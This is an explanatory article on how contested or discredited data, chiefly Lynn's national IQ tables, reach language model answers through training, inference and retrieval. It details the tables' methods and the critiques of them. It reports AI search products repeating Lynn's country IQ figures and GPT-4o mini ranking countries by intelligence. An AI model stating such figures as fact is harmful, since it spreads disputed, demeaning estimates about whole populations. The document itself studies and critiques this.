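# How discredited and contested datasets in training corpora shape model estimates

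## How a disputed number reaches a model's answer

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of web pages, books, papers and laws too large for anyone to read. Some of those documents report studies that journals have since withdrawn, and some contain statistics based on unsound methods or numbers that somebody made up. When a user asks for a quantity, the model can give one of those numbers as its answer, often without any indication of where it came from. Preventing this requires first finding out how the number reached the answer, because a fix that works for one path may not work for another.

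### Weights, training and retrieval

A model consists of weights, numbers set during training that determine how strongly its many small processing units are connected. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually followed slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this process uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Developers filter the text beforehand, mainly to remove harmful and duplicate material, but pretraining itself rewards predicting the next words well, whether or not they are true.

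Post-training comes after pretraining and uses far less text. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people or automatic checks approve of. This stage shapes how the model answers, including its tone, which requests it refuses, and how readily it expresses uncertainty.

Many products add retrieval, which means looking up documents when a question comes in and answering from them. The safety report distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which joins models to a chat window, web access and other parts. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. It adds the text of the page to the user's question as input, so it affects only that conversation. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points to studies in which models often ignore a supplied document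 that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining, and adds that the weights themselves can hold conflicting knowledge.

Here, an estimate is the figure or ranking a model gives when asked for a quantity, whether or not the model is recalling it. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, asked models for 178 statistics, most of which have probably never been published, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes whose blood mercury lies within a certain range. Most of the models came about as close as an average of five randomly drawn people or firms. Some estimates have even less basis. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. On the screen, all these answers look the same as a figure the model learned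 from a thousand pages.

### Five kinds of bad source

A contested dataset is one whose validity qualified people disagree about. The most common example in this field is the national IQ tables, which assign an average intelligence score to most countries. Some of their critics would call them discredited rather than contested.

A discredited dataset is one whose methods turned out to be unfit for how people used it. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal ballots and forecast that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who then won 46 of the 48 states. The ballots were real, but the magazine had drawn its mailing list largely from telephone directories and car registrations, so it reached too few poor voters.

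A fabricated figure is not based on any measurement. One example is the old claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, a number no experiment ever produced.

Retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper. In 2010, *The Lancet* retracted a 1998 paper on twelve children that had suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The paper is still online, with a retraction notice on it.

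The last kind, which is easy to overlook, is the officially corrected figure, one that the publisher itself has replaced. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, cites a European directive on working time in road transport. Its French version first required employers to keep records for at least one year. A later corrigendum, or official correction notice, changed this to two years.

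These labels matter because they call for different answers. For the directive, the only right reply is two years, and an authority backs it. As Gracia points out, a user who checks a wrong reply against the directive as first published will find the same error there, so checking the source won't catch it. The brain claim has no better number to replace the bad one, and the honest reply is that nobody measured it. A discredited poll was still about a real quantity, for which a sounder source may exist.

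A retracted paper can still contain correct numbers, even if it plagiarised them. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched to one training corpus, the notices cite plagiarism in 11% of cases and duplicate publication in 10%. Contested data are the hardest to handle, because a model that states the figure without qualification favours one side, and a model that withholds it comes close to favouring the other. Deleting everything with a bad label from the corpus is defensible for fabricated figures but much more doubtful for contested ones, because it also deletes the debate about them.

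### Three routes

The simplest route is through the model's weights. Pages containing the figure enter the training corpus, pretraining makes the figure a probable continuation, and the model later reproduces it without any document in its context. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models on the same corpus, but for one model in each pair they added passages, biographies and test questions, repeated up to 256 times. The more often a text occurred relative to the size of the corpus, the better the model memorised it. A figure that hundreds of websites have copied is therefore much more likely to be memorised than a correction that appears once, on the publisher's page.

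The second route is retrieval, which can bring a figure into an answer even if it was never in the training corpus. A page can affect a model's answers the same day it is published.

On the third route, the model infers the figure from a pattern, without any source stating it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) gives a harmless example in which the training text describes a woman who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French, but never mentions her native language. A model should still infer that it is French, using a rule that is usually but not always right.

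Numbers and rankings can arise in the same way, from patterns in the text that may have little to do with the quantity itself. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models throughout pretraining on which of two countries is larger or richer, and on similar questions about states, universities, films and people. Early on, the models mostly picked the name that had occurred more often in the text so far. In the corpus of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Fame and size are correlated to some extent, so this shortcut often gives the right answer. But at the earliest public stage of the largest OLMo 2 model, it also best explained the model's choices in eight of the nine tasks that asked for the smaller item, where the more famous name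 is usually wrong. That model later learned to compare areas properly, but the two smallest OLMo 2 models never did.

This can happen even when the right numbers are in the weights. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models for figures such as river lengths and city populations, and also for direct comparisons. Rankings derived from the models' own figures were more accurate than the comparisons the models gave directly. Popularity, the order of the two names in the question, and loose word association all biased the comparisons. Larger models relied more on their numbers, and reasoning in writing before answering helped models of every size. Neither team tested a disputed quantity, but it seems likely that a model could rank countries on one without drawing on any table of scores.

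### Telling the routes apart

The simplest way to test whether a figure came from search is to switch search off and ask again. If the figure disappears, retrieval probably supplied it. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, put 783 questions about settled facts to four models with and without search. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, answered 75.5% correctly without search and 90.7% with it, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 41.4% and 74.7% correctly. Answers about news depend far more on search. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), switching it off raised error rates by 31 to 46 percentage points, and the chatbot Grok 4 went from 0.8 errors a day to 12.2. A model with search available does not always use it, so an answer given with search on can still come from the weights. Checking this requires a log of the pages the system opened.

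If the figure survives, it is either stored or inferred, and the next step is to check whether the model could have produced it without the suspected source. If a model older than the source gives the same figure, the figure came from somewhere else, but a different figure would not settle the question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers' published cutoff dates are unreliable, since a model's knowledge sometimes extends a few months past them, and recommends using the model's release date as the safe limit.

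Later knowledge also leaks into old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a model from writing published between 1700 and 1913, and had to remove library stamps, catalogue entries and web addresses added later to the scans. They cite another historical model, with a cutoff of 1930, that correctly named the American president of 1936. If the older model does not give the disputed figure, that only suggests the newer model got it from the disputed source, because the two models also differ in many other ways.

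Retraining without the source is the cleanest test, but it takes the most compute. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this for short stretches of OLMo 2's pretraining. They picked facts the model had just learned, such as the capital of France, replaced the documents in that stretch that mentioned both "Paris" and "France" with unrelated ones, and trained over the stretch again. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when the team replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was between 17% and 44% of the text. So a model can still produce a figure after the pages that seem to state it are removed. It may have already learned the figure from earlier text, or it may piece it together from pages that each contain a part.

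Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model to test whether a bad figure affected its answers, and finding the figure in a public corpus is only weak evidence that it did. Gracia compared a model trained on a legal corpus containing uncorrected European laws with the general model it was built from. Gracia predicted that the legal model would favour the erroneous wording at least five percentage points more often. The legal model favoured it in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, and the general model in 54.6%. The comparison therefore gave no sign that training on the legal corpus had made the model prefer the errors.

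Small signs often distinguish a stored figure from an inferred one. If a ranking flips when the questioner swaps the two names, it depends more on word order than on any table. If a table omits a country and the model still gives a figure for it, that figure came from another source or was inferred from a pattern.

### An invented example: 100 pages about one country

In an invented example, a corpus contains 100 pages on the average IQ of a fictional country, Veltria. Seventy pages repeat a disputed figure of 84, another 20 quote that figure to criticise it, and the last 10 give a different figure, 97. The number 84 therefore appears on 90 pages, although only 70 assert that it is correct.

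Pretraining works on the words. Let each page contain the phrase "the average IQ in Veltria is" once, followed by its number, and let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to 84 at that point, with the rest going to 97. The average penalty that training tries to reduce is then

$$L(q) = -0.9 \ln q - 0.1 \ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.9$, where it comes to about 0.33. A model that discounted the critics' pages and gave 84 a probability of only 0.7 would incur a penalty of 0.44, and training would push it back up. If the system always outputs the most probable number, the 90% becomes 100%, and every user who asks gets 84.

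Part of the problem is that an objection can come after the number it disputes. A critic might write "the average IQ in Veltria is 84, according to a table that no serious psychologist accepts". Up to the number, this sentence is identical to one from a page that endorses the figure, so the model has to predict the number without having seen the objection. The model also learns that such objections sometimes follow the number, but a short answer stops before reaching them. Where the criticism comes first ("a widely rejected table claims that..."), the model can learn to tell the two contexts apart, but a user's neutral question contains no such cue. How far real models confuse quoting with endorsing is an empirical question, which researchers have tested by training models on documents that debunk a claim.

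Real corpora are messier than this because wording varies, filters remove some pages, and other pages exist in dozens of copies. Kalai and colleagues still give reasons to expect the same basic tendency, since the standard pretraining objective pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text, and models at this stage may replicate errors in that text. Post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions. It can also have the opposite effect, because most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which favours a bare number over an account of the dispute.

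Deleting the 70 pages that endorse the figure would not remove it either. Of the 30 pages left, 20 quote the 84 only to criticise it, so by the same arithmetic the model would give it a probability of two thirds. Retrieval could work better, at least in principle. Ten pages drawn at random from the original 100 would include, on average, two that criticise the figure, and the system would have their full text in its context before it produced a number.

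## How the national IQ tables were made and why they are disputed

Veltria's 84 is invented, but the national IQ tables list similar figures for real countries, on a scale where Britain scores 100. The tables began with Richard Lynn, a psychologist at Ulster University in Northern Ireland who called himself a scientific racist. In 1991 he surveyed test results from around the world in an article on race differences for *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal known for publishing such work. In 2002 he and the Finnish political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published *IQ and the Wealth of Nations*, which compared countries rather than races. The book gave figures for 185 countries, although it had test results for only 81 of them, and argued that differences in average intelligence help explain why some countries are rich and others poor.

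Lynn and Vanhanen published revised tables in 2006 and 2012. In 2019 Lynn published another version with David Becker, a German researcher who now maintains the database and gives its releases version numbers. In a friendly review, Kirkegaard (2019) described version 1.3.2, which fixed small errors in the printed book and added a few studies. According to McLaughlin's hostile essay *Bad Science, Good Politics*, the 2023 update contains 660 studies from 130 countries. A country's average IQ as given on a web page may therefore come from any of several versions.

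### How a country gets its number

Lynn and Vanhanen mostly collected studies that other people had carried out for other reasons. A sample might be the pupils of one school, children in a malaria study, or emigrants tested abroad. The first step was to put each sample's result on the British scale. In its simplest form the conversion is

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{m - m_B}{s_B},$$

where $m$ is the sample's average raw score, and $m_B$ and $s_B$ are the average and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of British people of the same age on the same test.

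The second step corrects for the Flynn effect, the rise in average test scores over the twentieth century. Suppose a sample averages 75 on British norms set twenty years earlier. If British scores rose by 0.3 points a year over that period, a British group tested in the same year as the sample would have averaged 106 on those norms. The compiler therefore subtracts six points and records 69.

A conversion can be arithmetically correct and still give a strange result. *The dangers of unsystematic selection methods and the representativeness of 46 samples* (Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas, 2010) describes a study of children in southern Sudan who had little experience of using a pencil. They averaged 50 on a test that asked them to draw a man and 94 on a test that didn't require a pencil. Lynn and his co-author Gerhard Meisenberg entered the group at 69, while Wicherts and colleagues put it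 at 84.

The compiler then has to combine the studies from each country. The demographer Lyman Stone traced the database's spreadsheet formulas and found that they average the studies by sample size, with no adjustment for who was in the samples (*National IQs (Probably) Aren't Valid*, 2025). The American entries include 176 Native American students who had been referred for testing and 582 twins who were not selected at random. Cambodia has three samples, all from Phnom Penh. University students born around 1973 scored about 60, students born around 1993 scored about 80, and a group of children born around 2007 scored about 20 points higher still. Either Cambodians improved by about 40 points in 34 years or the samples are not comparable, and in both cases a single average describes none of the three groups.

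The 2006 IQ figure for Equatorial Guinea was mistakenly based on children with intellectual disabilities in Spain, according to a paper that left the country out for this reason. A reader quoted the paper in the comments on statistician Gelman's blog post *Jelte Wicherts lays down the stats on IQ* (2010).

Countries without any data got a figure from their neighbours. In the 2019 version, Lynn and Becker took the three countries with the longest shared land borders that had test results, and averaged their scores in proportion to the length of the border. Islands got the plain average of the three nearest countries with data. Suppose that Veltria shares 600 km of border with a country that scores 80, 300 km with one that scores 88 and 100 km with one that scores 96. Its own figure is then

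$$0.6 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 88 + 0.1 \times 96 = 84,$$

although nobody in Veltria has ever taken a test.

Filling in missing countries from their neighbours is probably not the worst problem with the tables, though critics often cite it as proof that the figures are fake. The pseudonymous writer Cremieux, in *National IQs Are Valid*, compared the figures that Lynn and Vanhanen filled in for 102 countries in 2002 with later estimates for the same countries. The two sets correlated at 0.90, and the old figures were 1.5 points higher on average. Neighbouring countries do tend to have similar scores, but the method cannot correct an error that they share. If the measured figures for a region are ten points too low, the filled-in ones will be about ten points too low, and a later table that keeps the same error will appear to confirm them.

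### Which samples count

Scholars have argued most about sub-Saharan Africa, where the tables give their lowest figures. Lynn's books put the average there at about 68. Wicherts, a Dutch specialist in research methods, and several colleagues published new reviews of the literature in 2010. *A systematic literature review of the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africans* (2010) put the average at about 82 on British norms, or close to 80 after the Flynn correction, for tests other than Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used nonverbal puzzle test. For Raven's, the team found an average of about 78. *Devastating criticism of Richard Lynn* (2011), an anonymous blog post, quotes their judgement that Lynn had missed much of the literature and made conversion errors that lowered scores.

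Those conversion errors explain little of the gap that remained. At first, the two sides' figures for the same samples correlated at 0.71. After Wicherts and colleagues exchanged letters with Lynn, the two sides agreed on all but two samples, and the correlation rose to 0.99. Their averages still differed by about eleven points because Lynn and Meisenberg left out, as unrepresentative, 18 of the 44 samples that Wicherts and colleagues had used. Lynn and Meisenberg also added two others and got an average of 69.

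Suppose, as an invented example, that seven studies of one population report average IQs of 63, 66, 70, 72, 80, 88 and 91. Their mean is 75.7. If a reviewer drops the three studies above 75, the mean falls to 67.75, the lowest that any four of the seven could give. That may still be the better estimate if, for example, the three high-scoring studies all came from expensive private schools. The averages alone don't show whether the reviewer was right to drop the studies. That depends on whether the reason for dropping them would also have applied to a low-scoring study.

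Wicherts and colleagues tested this. Two doctoral students rated 46 African samples on five points: whether the sample was random, whether it was balanced by region, income or similar factors, whether the people tested were healthy, whether their socioeconomic status was normal for the place, and whether the original authors called the sample representative. The students did not know the samples' scores or which samples Lynn and Meisenberg had accepted. Wicherts, who knew both, also rated the samples, and the majority rating was used.

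Together, the five ratings explained 6.6% of the variation in which samples Lynn and Meisenberg included, which is no more than chance could produce. A sample's average IQ explained 55.8%. The correlation between average IQ and inclusion was −0.88, so the higher a sample scored, the less likely they were to keep it. They kept every sample with an average below 70 and rejected every one above 85.

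Lynn and Meisenberg's decisions about individual samples also look inconsistent. They rejected a carefully balanced South African sample, which averaged well above 80, as too well educated, but accepted a sample of African immigrants in Belgium who had all finished high school and averaged 70. They excluded pupils of a fee-paying Nigerian school who averaged 96, but kept two other samples from fee-paying schools, which averaged 59 and 72. They counted unknown ages against a sample of children averaging 91, but not against five samples averaging between 63 and 72.

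Wicherts and colleagues also pooled all the samples they could find, 109 with a total of 37,811 test-takers, and got an average of 76.5. Lowering that average to 69 would require discarding all 57 samples above 74.5, which include about two-thirds of the test-takers. When they kept only the nine samples that met at least four of the five criteria, the average was between 79 and 80.

Lynn had a serious answer, which Cremieux quotes at length. Many African children never went to school, and those who did scored higher than those who did not. Secondary schools were more selective still. They had entrance exams and, in parts of East Africa, places for only about one child in ten. Studies of secondary pupils therefore overstate the national average, so a reviewer has good reason to exclude them, even though this removes high scores.

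In their review of Raven's tests, Wicherts and colleagues adjusted for the absence of unschooled children from the samples. The average after the Flynn correction was 77. They assumed that a fifth of Africans did not attend school and gave that group an IQ of 71, which lowered the overall figure by about one point, to $0.8 \times 77 + 0.2 \times 71 = 75.8$. Lynn would say that the pupils in the samples were themselves a select group. The blind ratings are of limited help with this objection because the two sides disagree most about social status, on which the raters agreed only moderately with one another (0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.83 for random selection). The ratings show that Lynn and Meisenberg applied no consistent rule, but not that every sample they rejected was typical of its country.

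Lynn also thought it improbable that some Nigerian children had averaged 85 and 88, because Black Americans average about the same and live in a far richer country. This argument hurts his case, because he was doubting samples because of their results. Researchers may reasonably recheck a surprising number, but if they exclude it just because it is surprising, the final average will drift towards what they expected at the start, which is the bias that Wicherts and colleagues describe.

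In *Fertility Really Isn't Dysgenic*, Stone calls all the data very poor and doubts that either Lynn's side or his critics are very honest about their inclusion criteria. The charge of dishonesty seems unfair to Wicherts and colleagues, who stated their criteria and published the ratings for every sample. But they partly agree with him about the quality of the data. Their review *Raven's test performance of sub-Saharan Africans* found that Raven's tests are relatively weak indicators of general intelligence in African samples and agree rather poorly with other tests of it. Their own figure of about 80 is therefore an average of scores on Western tests, and they think much more study is needed to establish whether those tests measure the same ability in Africa as in the West. Cremieux answers that there is little evidence of bias in the tests, and cites a comparison of British and South African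 test-takers in which the bias favoured the South Africans.

### The case for the tables

Defenders say the figures have changed little through repeated revision. The 2002 table put sub-Saharan Africa 1.9 points lower and Europe one point higher than what Cremieux calls the current best estimates. For the 2012 table, both differences are half a point or less. Defenders argue that if Lynn had biased the numbers, later and more careful versions should have moved away from his.

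If two versions of the IQ tables draw on many of the same studies, their agreement shows mainly that the compilers calculated consistently. Wicherts told Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn papers, that Becker had fixed some methodological problems but that the new database "inherited many of the fundamental flaws" of the old one. The site's article, *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database*, also reports his advice against using the new database in peer-reviewed research until someone has rigorously validated it.

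Cremieux anticipates this reply and cites data that Lynn had no part in, the World Bank's Harmonized Learning Outcomes, which put school tests from many countries on one scale. These scores correlate at 0.83 with Lynn's figures, and at 0.89 when the filled-in countries are left out. This is the best evidence in the tables' favour, and it rules out the idea that the figures are noise, since countries with low figures do, on the whole, have pupils who do badly on school tests.

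A high correlation is much weaker evidence that the levels are right. Suppose four countries score 70, 80, 90 and 100 on a perfect test, and a compiler records 60, 72, 90 and 100. The two lowest figures are ten and eight points too low, yet the correlation is 0.99. Lynn's figures show an error of this kind in Cremieux's own comparison, where they are about five points too low for sub-Saharan Africa when measured against the World Bank data, but off by less than one for Europe. Cremieux calls the five points "piddling", but they are almost half of the eleven points in dispute between Lynn and Wicherts.

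School tests don't settle the true level either. Cremieux converts the World Bank data into an average of 71 for sub-Saharan Africa, while *A systematic literature review of the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africans* cites predictions of around 82 from international studies of school achievement. The gap between these two figures is as large as the gap between the IQ estimates they were meant to check.

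Another common objection is that no country could function with an average IQ of 70, because scores around that level are often taken as a sign of intellectual disability. Cremieux replies that psychiatrists diagnose disability only when a person with a low score also has trouble coping with everyday life compared with others of the same age and background. Someone who scores 70 because of a brain injury or a rare mutation usually has such trouble, but someone with the same score after little schooling and poor nutrition, in a population where that score is normal, may not.

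Stone accepts much of this but asks about the spread of scores. An IQ figure normally implies a standard deviation of 15 points around the average. With an average of 65, about 16% of people would score below 50, compared with roughly one in 2,300 where the average is 100. Many would score in the thirties and some in the twenties, and Stone argues that people with scores that low depend on others all their lives, whatever the cause. By his rough arithmetic, the recorded rates of cognitive disability in Africa are 20% to 50% too low to fit this distribution. The spread could be narrower in those countries, but Stone thinks diseases and injuries should make it wider because they affect only some children.

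Cremieux concedes that figures below 60 have little support. Lynn himself doubted them and raised the most extreme ones to a minimum value. That still leaves the countries with averages in the 60s, where Stone's question is strongest. The margins of error are also widest where the figures are lowest. In the newest set of estimates that Stone examined, the standard error was 0.7 points for Norway and 3.9 points for countries with averages under 80, which gives the latter a margin of nearly eight points either way. That margin covers only random sampling error and leaves out any error from choosing the wrong samples.

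### Repair or retract

The psychologist Russell Warne argues for repairing the tables instead of rejecting them. The obvious repairs would be to set the inclusion rules before looking at scores, drop samples like the referred students, and print a margin of error beside each figure. Since the database lists its studies, anyone can recalculate the figures.

Test data that Warne supplied from Kenya and Ghana show why the tables are hard to correct. Cremieux calculates that the Kenyan sample, from 1997, averages 79 and the Ghanaian sample, from 2015, averages 92, on a scale where the American average is 100. Both are far above Lynn's figures. But the Kenyans were eighth-graders in Nairobi at a time when the average Kenyan adult had 4.7 years of schooling, and 61% of the Ghanaians had at least 16 years of education. Cremieux asks readers to mentally lower the scores by however much they think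 these advantages raised them. A corrected table would need a specific adjustment, and there is little evidence for choosing one.

Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, told Retraction Watch that the database has "absolutely no scientific merit whatsoever" and that journals should retract every paper based on it. She argues that the samples are systematically unrepresentative, with too many children and rural people for some countries, so any conclusion drawn from them is worthless. She also argues that each published paper that uses the data makes the next author's use look legitimate. She had already co-written *Journals that published Richard Lynn's racist 'research' articles should retract them* (2024) with Samorodnitsky, Bird and other colleagues.

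The second reason is hard to dismiss. One researcher with several papers on Sear's list anonymously told Retraction Watch that they had used the figures for work on economic growth without being fully aware of the controversy. The researcher said that people in developing countries are far from those debates and under pressure to publish.

But Sear's rule, read literally, would cover papers that use the figures only as an example and the few that cite them to criticise them. It would also cover the paper quoted under Gelman's post, which took its estimates from Lynn and Vanhanen so that readers could compare its results with earlier work, and which reported the Equatorial Guinea mistake in the same passage. It seems more defensible to retract a paper if its conclusion depends on the tables, and to attach a warning if it doesn't.

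Lynn's defenders also see a political campaign against him. Aporia, a magazine sympathetic to his work, objects that the campaigners attack his articles as the product of white supremacism even though he ranked East Asian countries highest. The findings about sample selection do not depend on his motives, because Wicherts and colleagues based theirs only on the scores and the ratings.

### From the books into the journals

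The 2002 book got bad reviews from the start. The psychologists Susan Barnett and Wendy Williams, quoted by Encyclopedia.pub, called its comparisons between countries "virtually meaningless". Researchers used the numbers anyway. A table with one value per country is easy to correlate with other national statistics, such as income, climate or disease, and Sear has listed 174 studies that used the numbers this way. Some psychologists also celebrated the work. In 2012 the journal *Personality and Individual Differences* published a special issue in Lynn's honour, and the contributors presented him with a ceremonial sword at a dinner in London, according to Samorodnitsky and colleagues.

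The best-known of these studies appeared in 2010 in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, one of Britain's leading biology journals. Christopher Eppig and colleagues at the University of New Mexico compared the national figures with rates of infectious disease and concluded that parasites hold back children's brain development. *The Washington Post* and *Science* covered the study, and Eppig wrote about it for *Scientific American*. Readers of those articles would have encountered the tables as data about public health, in a context far removed from Lynn's views on race.

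The journal retracted the paper in 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'*, the editors received criticism of the data in July 2023 and made their decision in January 2024. They found the criticisms convincing and judged that revised versions of the dataset had not solved the problems. Eppig and colleagues admitted at least some of the flaws but maintained that their conclusions were reliable. The editors also said that they had weighed the harm of portraying whole populations as below normal intelligence, so critics of the decision could ask how much of it was based on evidence.

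Christopher Hassall and Thomas Sherratt reanalysed the same question in 2011 to demonstrate a statistical method. After the retraction they asked for a notice on their paper, and Sherratt wanted a "public health warning" on the data. Hassall was reluctant to withdraw the whole article. He said that the method did not depend on the data and that the analysis led to the same conclusions with scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. That helps the defenders, since the tables and school tests again agree, but it also suggests that many authors could have used the school tests in the first place.

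In November 2025 the journal *Cross-Cultural Research* retracted a 2023 paper by Federico León, "Likely Electromagnetic Foundations of Gender Inequality", after Sear complained and the publisher had it reviewed again. León agreed to the retraction. By then Sear had written to editors at 18 journals, and these two retractions were the only result. She said most of the others had ignored or dismissed her. Aporia credits the campaign with the retraction of another paper by the psychologist Heiner Rindermann.

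A retraction also applies only to the retracted paper, not to other sources that use the same figures. Lynn's books discuss their weak samples, as Cremieux stresses, but the coloured maps that people share online omit those cautions. The maps show a score based on thousands of test-takers in the same way as one estimated from neighbouring countries. AI search tools have also repeated the figures in their answers.

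Elsevier, which publishes *Intelligence* and *Personality and Individual Differences*, has the largest decision to make. In December 2024, Devlin and Pegg reported in *The Guardian* that the company was reviewing its decision to publish Lynn's work (*IQ papers of British 'race scientist' under review after calls for retraction*). The company's website carries over a hundred articles by Lynn, among them several versions of the dataset. A month later, Elsevier appointed two new editors at *Intelligence* against the outgoing editor's advice. *The unfortunate appointment process for the editorship of the journal Intelligence* criticizes this decision. Aporia reports that mass resignations followed in response, and suspects a link with the review but offers no proof. In late 2025, a spokesperson told Retraction Watch that Elsevier had asked prominent scientists to help it reach a consensus on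 the flaws in the database and similar projects, and that this work was "nearing completion". As of early December 2026, Elsevier does not appear to have announced a result.

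## What AI systems say about intelligence by country

In October 2024, WIRED reported that Patrik Hermansson, who studies racism for the British campaign group Hope Not Hate, had searched Google for national IQs. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise web pages above the usual links, gave him 80 for Pakistan, 75.2 for Kenya and 45.07 for Sierra Leone. According to Mind Matters' *Why Google Search does not sum up the world's knowledge*, he recognised the numbers immediately because they came from the Lynn dataset he was trying to debunk. People of Color in Tech's *Google, Microsoft, Perplexity AI Search Results Promote Debunked Racist Research* (2024) reports that WIRED confirmed his findings and found that Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity also drew on Lynn's work.

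Even defenders of the tables would struggle to justify the figure for Sierra Leone, since Cremieux concedes that averages below 60 have little support. Yet its two decimal places make it look carefully measured.

Google and Microsoft replied that good pages can be scarce for very specific queries, and that their answers link to sources so that users can check them. Google gave Scientific American the same explanation for its article *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of 'Race Science'*. The explanation is partly right. When Mind Matters tried "Pakistan IQ" and "Sierra Leone IQ" on a smaller search engine, none of the links led to an academic source. Researchers call this a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the results. But good criticism of Lynn's African figures had been in print since 2010. Lynn's figures probably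 still appear instead because his tables have a number beside each country's name, which matches the query, while Wicherts and colleagues published an average for a whole region. The geneticist Adam Rutherford put some of the blame on scientists who had cited Lynn uncritically for years.

All three products look up pages before answering, and Google's explanation concerns what was on the web, not how it trained its model. The episode is therefore good evidence that the tables reached users through retrieval. It provides no evidence about whether the models also learned the tables in training, because nobody reported asking the same questions with search turned off. Deleting Lynn's tables from the training corpus would probably not have changed these answers, but choosing better pages could have.

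Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these searches on current systems. The nearest later test is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), done with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The AI summaries above search results on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo debunked most of the false stories, but chatbots did so more often. The summaries also left false stories unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. National IQ may be even harder for AI systems to handle, because they can look up a debunking of a false story, but there is no agreed figure for a country such as Sierra Leone.

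### Twenty million forced choices

The largest study of how a model ranks places is *The silicon gaze*, published by Kerche, Zook and Graham in January 2026. Between March and May 2025, they put 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions compared countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods on 311 points, including safety, bread and how smart their people are. The team used OpenAI's API and describes no search tool, so the answers presumably came from the model's weights.

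When asked openly which country is best, ChatGPT replied with a long list of criteria. The team therefore asked about two places at a time and told it to answer with only one name ("You have to pick one."). For some questions the model always chose whichever country came first, so they asked about every pair in both orders. With 197 countries, that takes $197 \times 196 = 38{,}612$ queries for each point of comparison.

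A country gained a point for each country it beat in both orders, lost a point for each that beat it in both, and got nothing where the two answers conflicted. If Veltria, the invented country from earlier, beat 60 countries, lost to 110 and had conflicting answers for the other 26, its score would be −50. Scores can range from −196 to 196.

When asked where people are smarter, the model placed every high-income country in the top group, along with many middle-income ones such as China and India. It placed most African countries in the lowest group, with only Tunisia and South Africa above the middle and Chad last. Within Brazil, it favoured richer states such as São Paulo over northern ones such as Amazonas and Maranhão.

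These rankings are fairly stable, since repeating a question produced the same answer 97% of the time. About 16% of country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal, most often when the question was insulting, such as one about stupidity or ugliness. Kerche and colleagues suspect that post-training caused this. If so, post-training affects the wording more than the content, because a ranking of where people are smarter also implies where they are less smart.

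The method hides how strong each preference is. The team set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0.1. That setting in effect raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results, so a leaning of 60 to 40 becomes

$$\frac{0.6^{10}}{0.6^{10} + 0.4^{10}} \approx 0.98.$$

A slight preference for a country therefore gives it almost as many points as an overwhelming one. Chad came last because the model rarely picked it, but its rank is weak evidence of how large a gap the model would put between Chad and other countries if it could answer with a number.

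Kerche and colleagues explain their maps with five overlapping types of bias. Availability bias comes from the amount of text that is easy to collect, most of it in English and from rich countries. They think this is why France came first for bread while much of Africa did badly despite its own baking traditions. Pattern bias comes from how often particular words occur together, and it is their main explanation for the intelligence map. Averaging bias flattens many different accounts into the most familiar one, as when Iran tops the ranking for poetry because of a few famous poets. Trope bias repeats clichés. Costa Rica came first for "better vibes", probably because travel writers love its slogan "pura vida". Proxy bias substitutes something countable for something vague, such as venture capital for entrepreneurial spirit.

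### From a ranking to its cause

Lynn's tables also broadly have rich countries at the top and African ones at the bottom. But a list of countries by income would look similar, and so would a list by school results, since the World Bank's school scores correlate at 0.83 with Lynn's figures.

Kerche and colleagues say the model reproduces common phrases like "smart Finns" or "high-IQ Singapore" rather than drawing on educational statistics. This is plausible, but they did not count the phrases, and OpenAI has not released the training corpus. In a note, they call their discussion interpretive and leave correlations with other measures to future papers. Even if they are right about the phrases, some people who call Singapore "high-IQ" online may have got the idea from Lynn.

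The map conflicts with Lynn and Vanhanen's tables on India and South Africa. Their books put India at about 82, below most of Latin America, but the model put India in the top group and Latin America mostly in the middle. Wealth doesn't explain India's position either, because India is poorer than most of Latin America, though the reputation of Indian engineers might. The books also put South Africa about ten points below Egypt and Morocco, while the model ranked it above both. The tables may still have influenced the rest of the order, but these two mismatches make simple copying unlikely.

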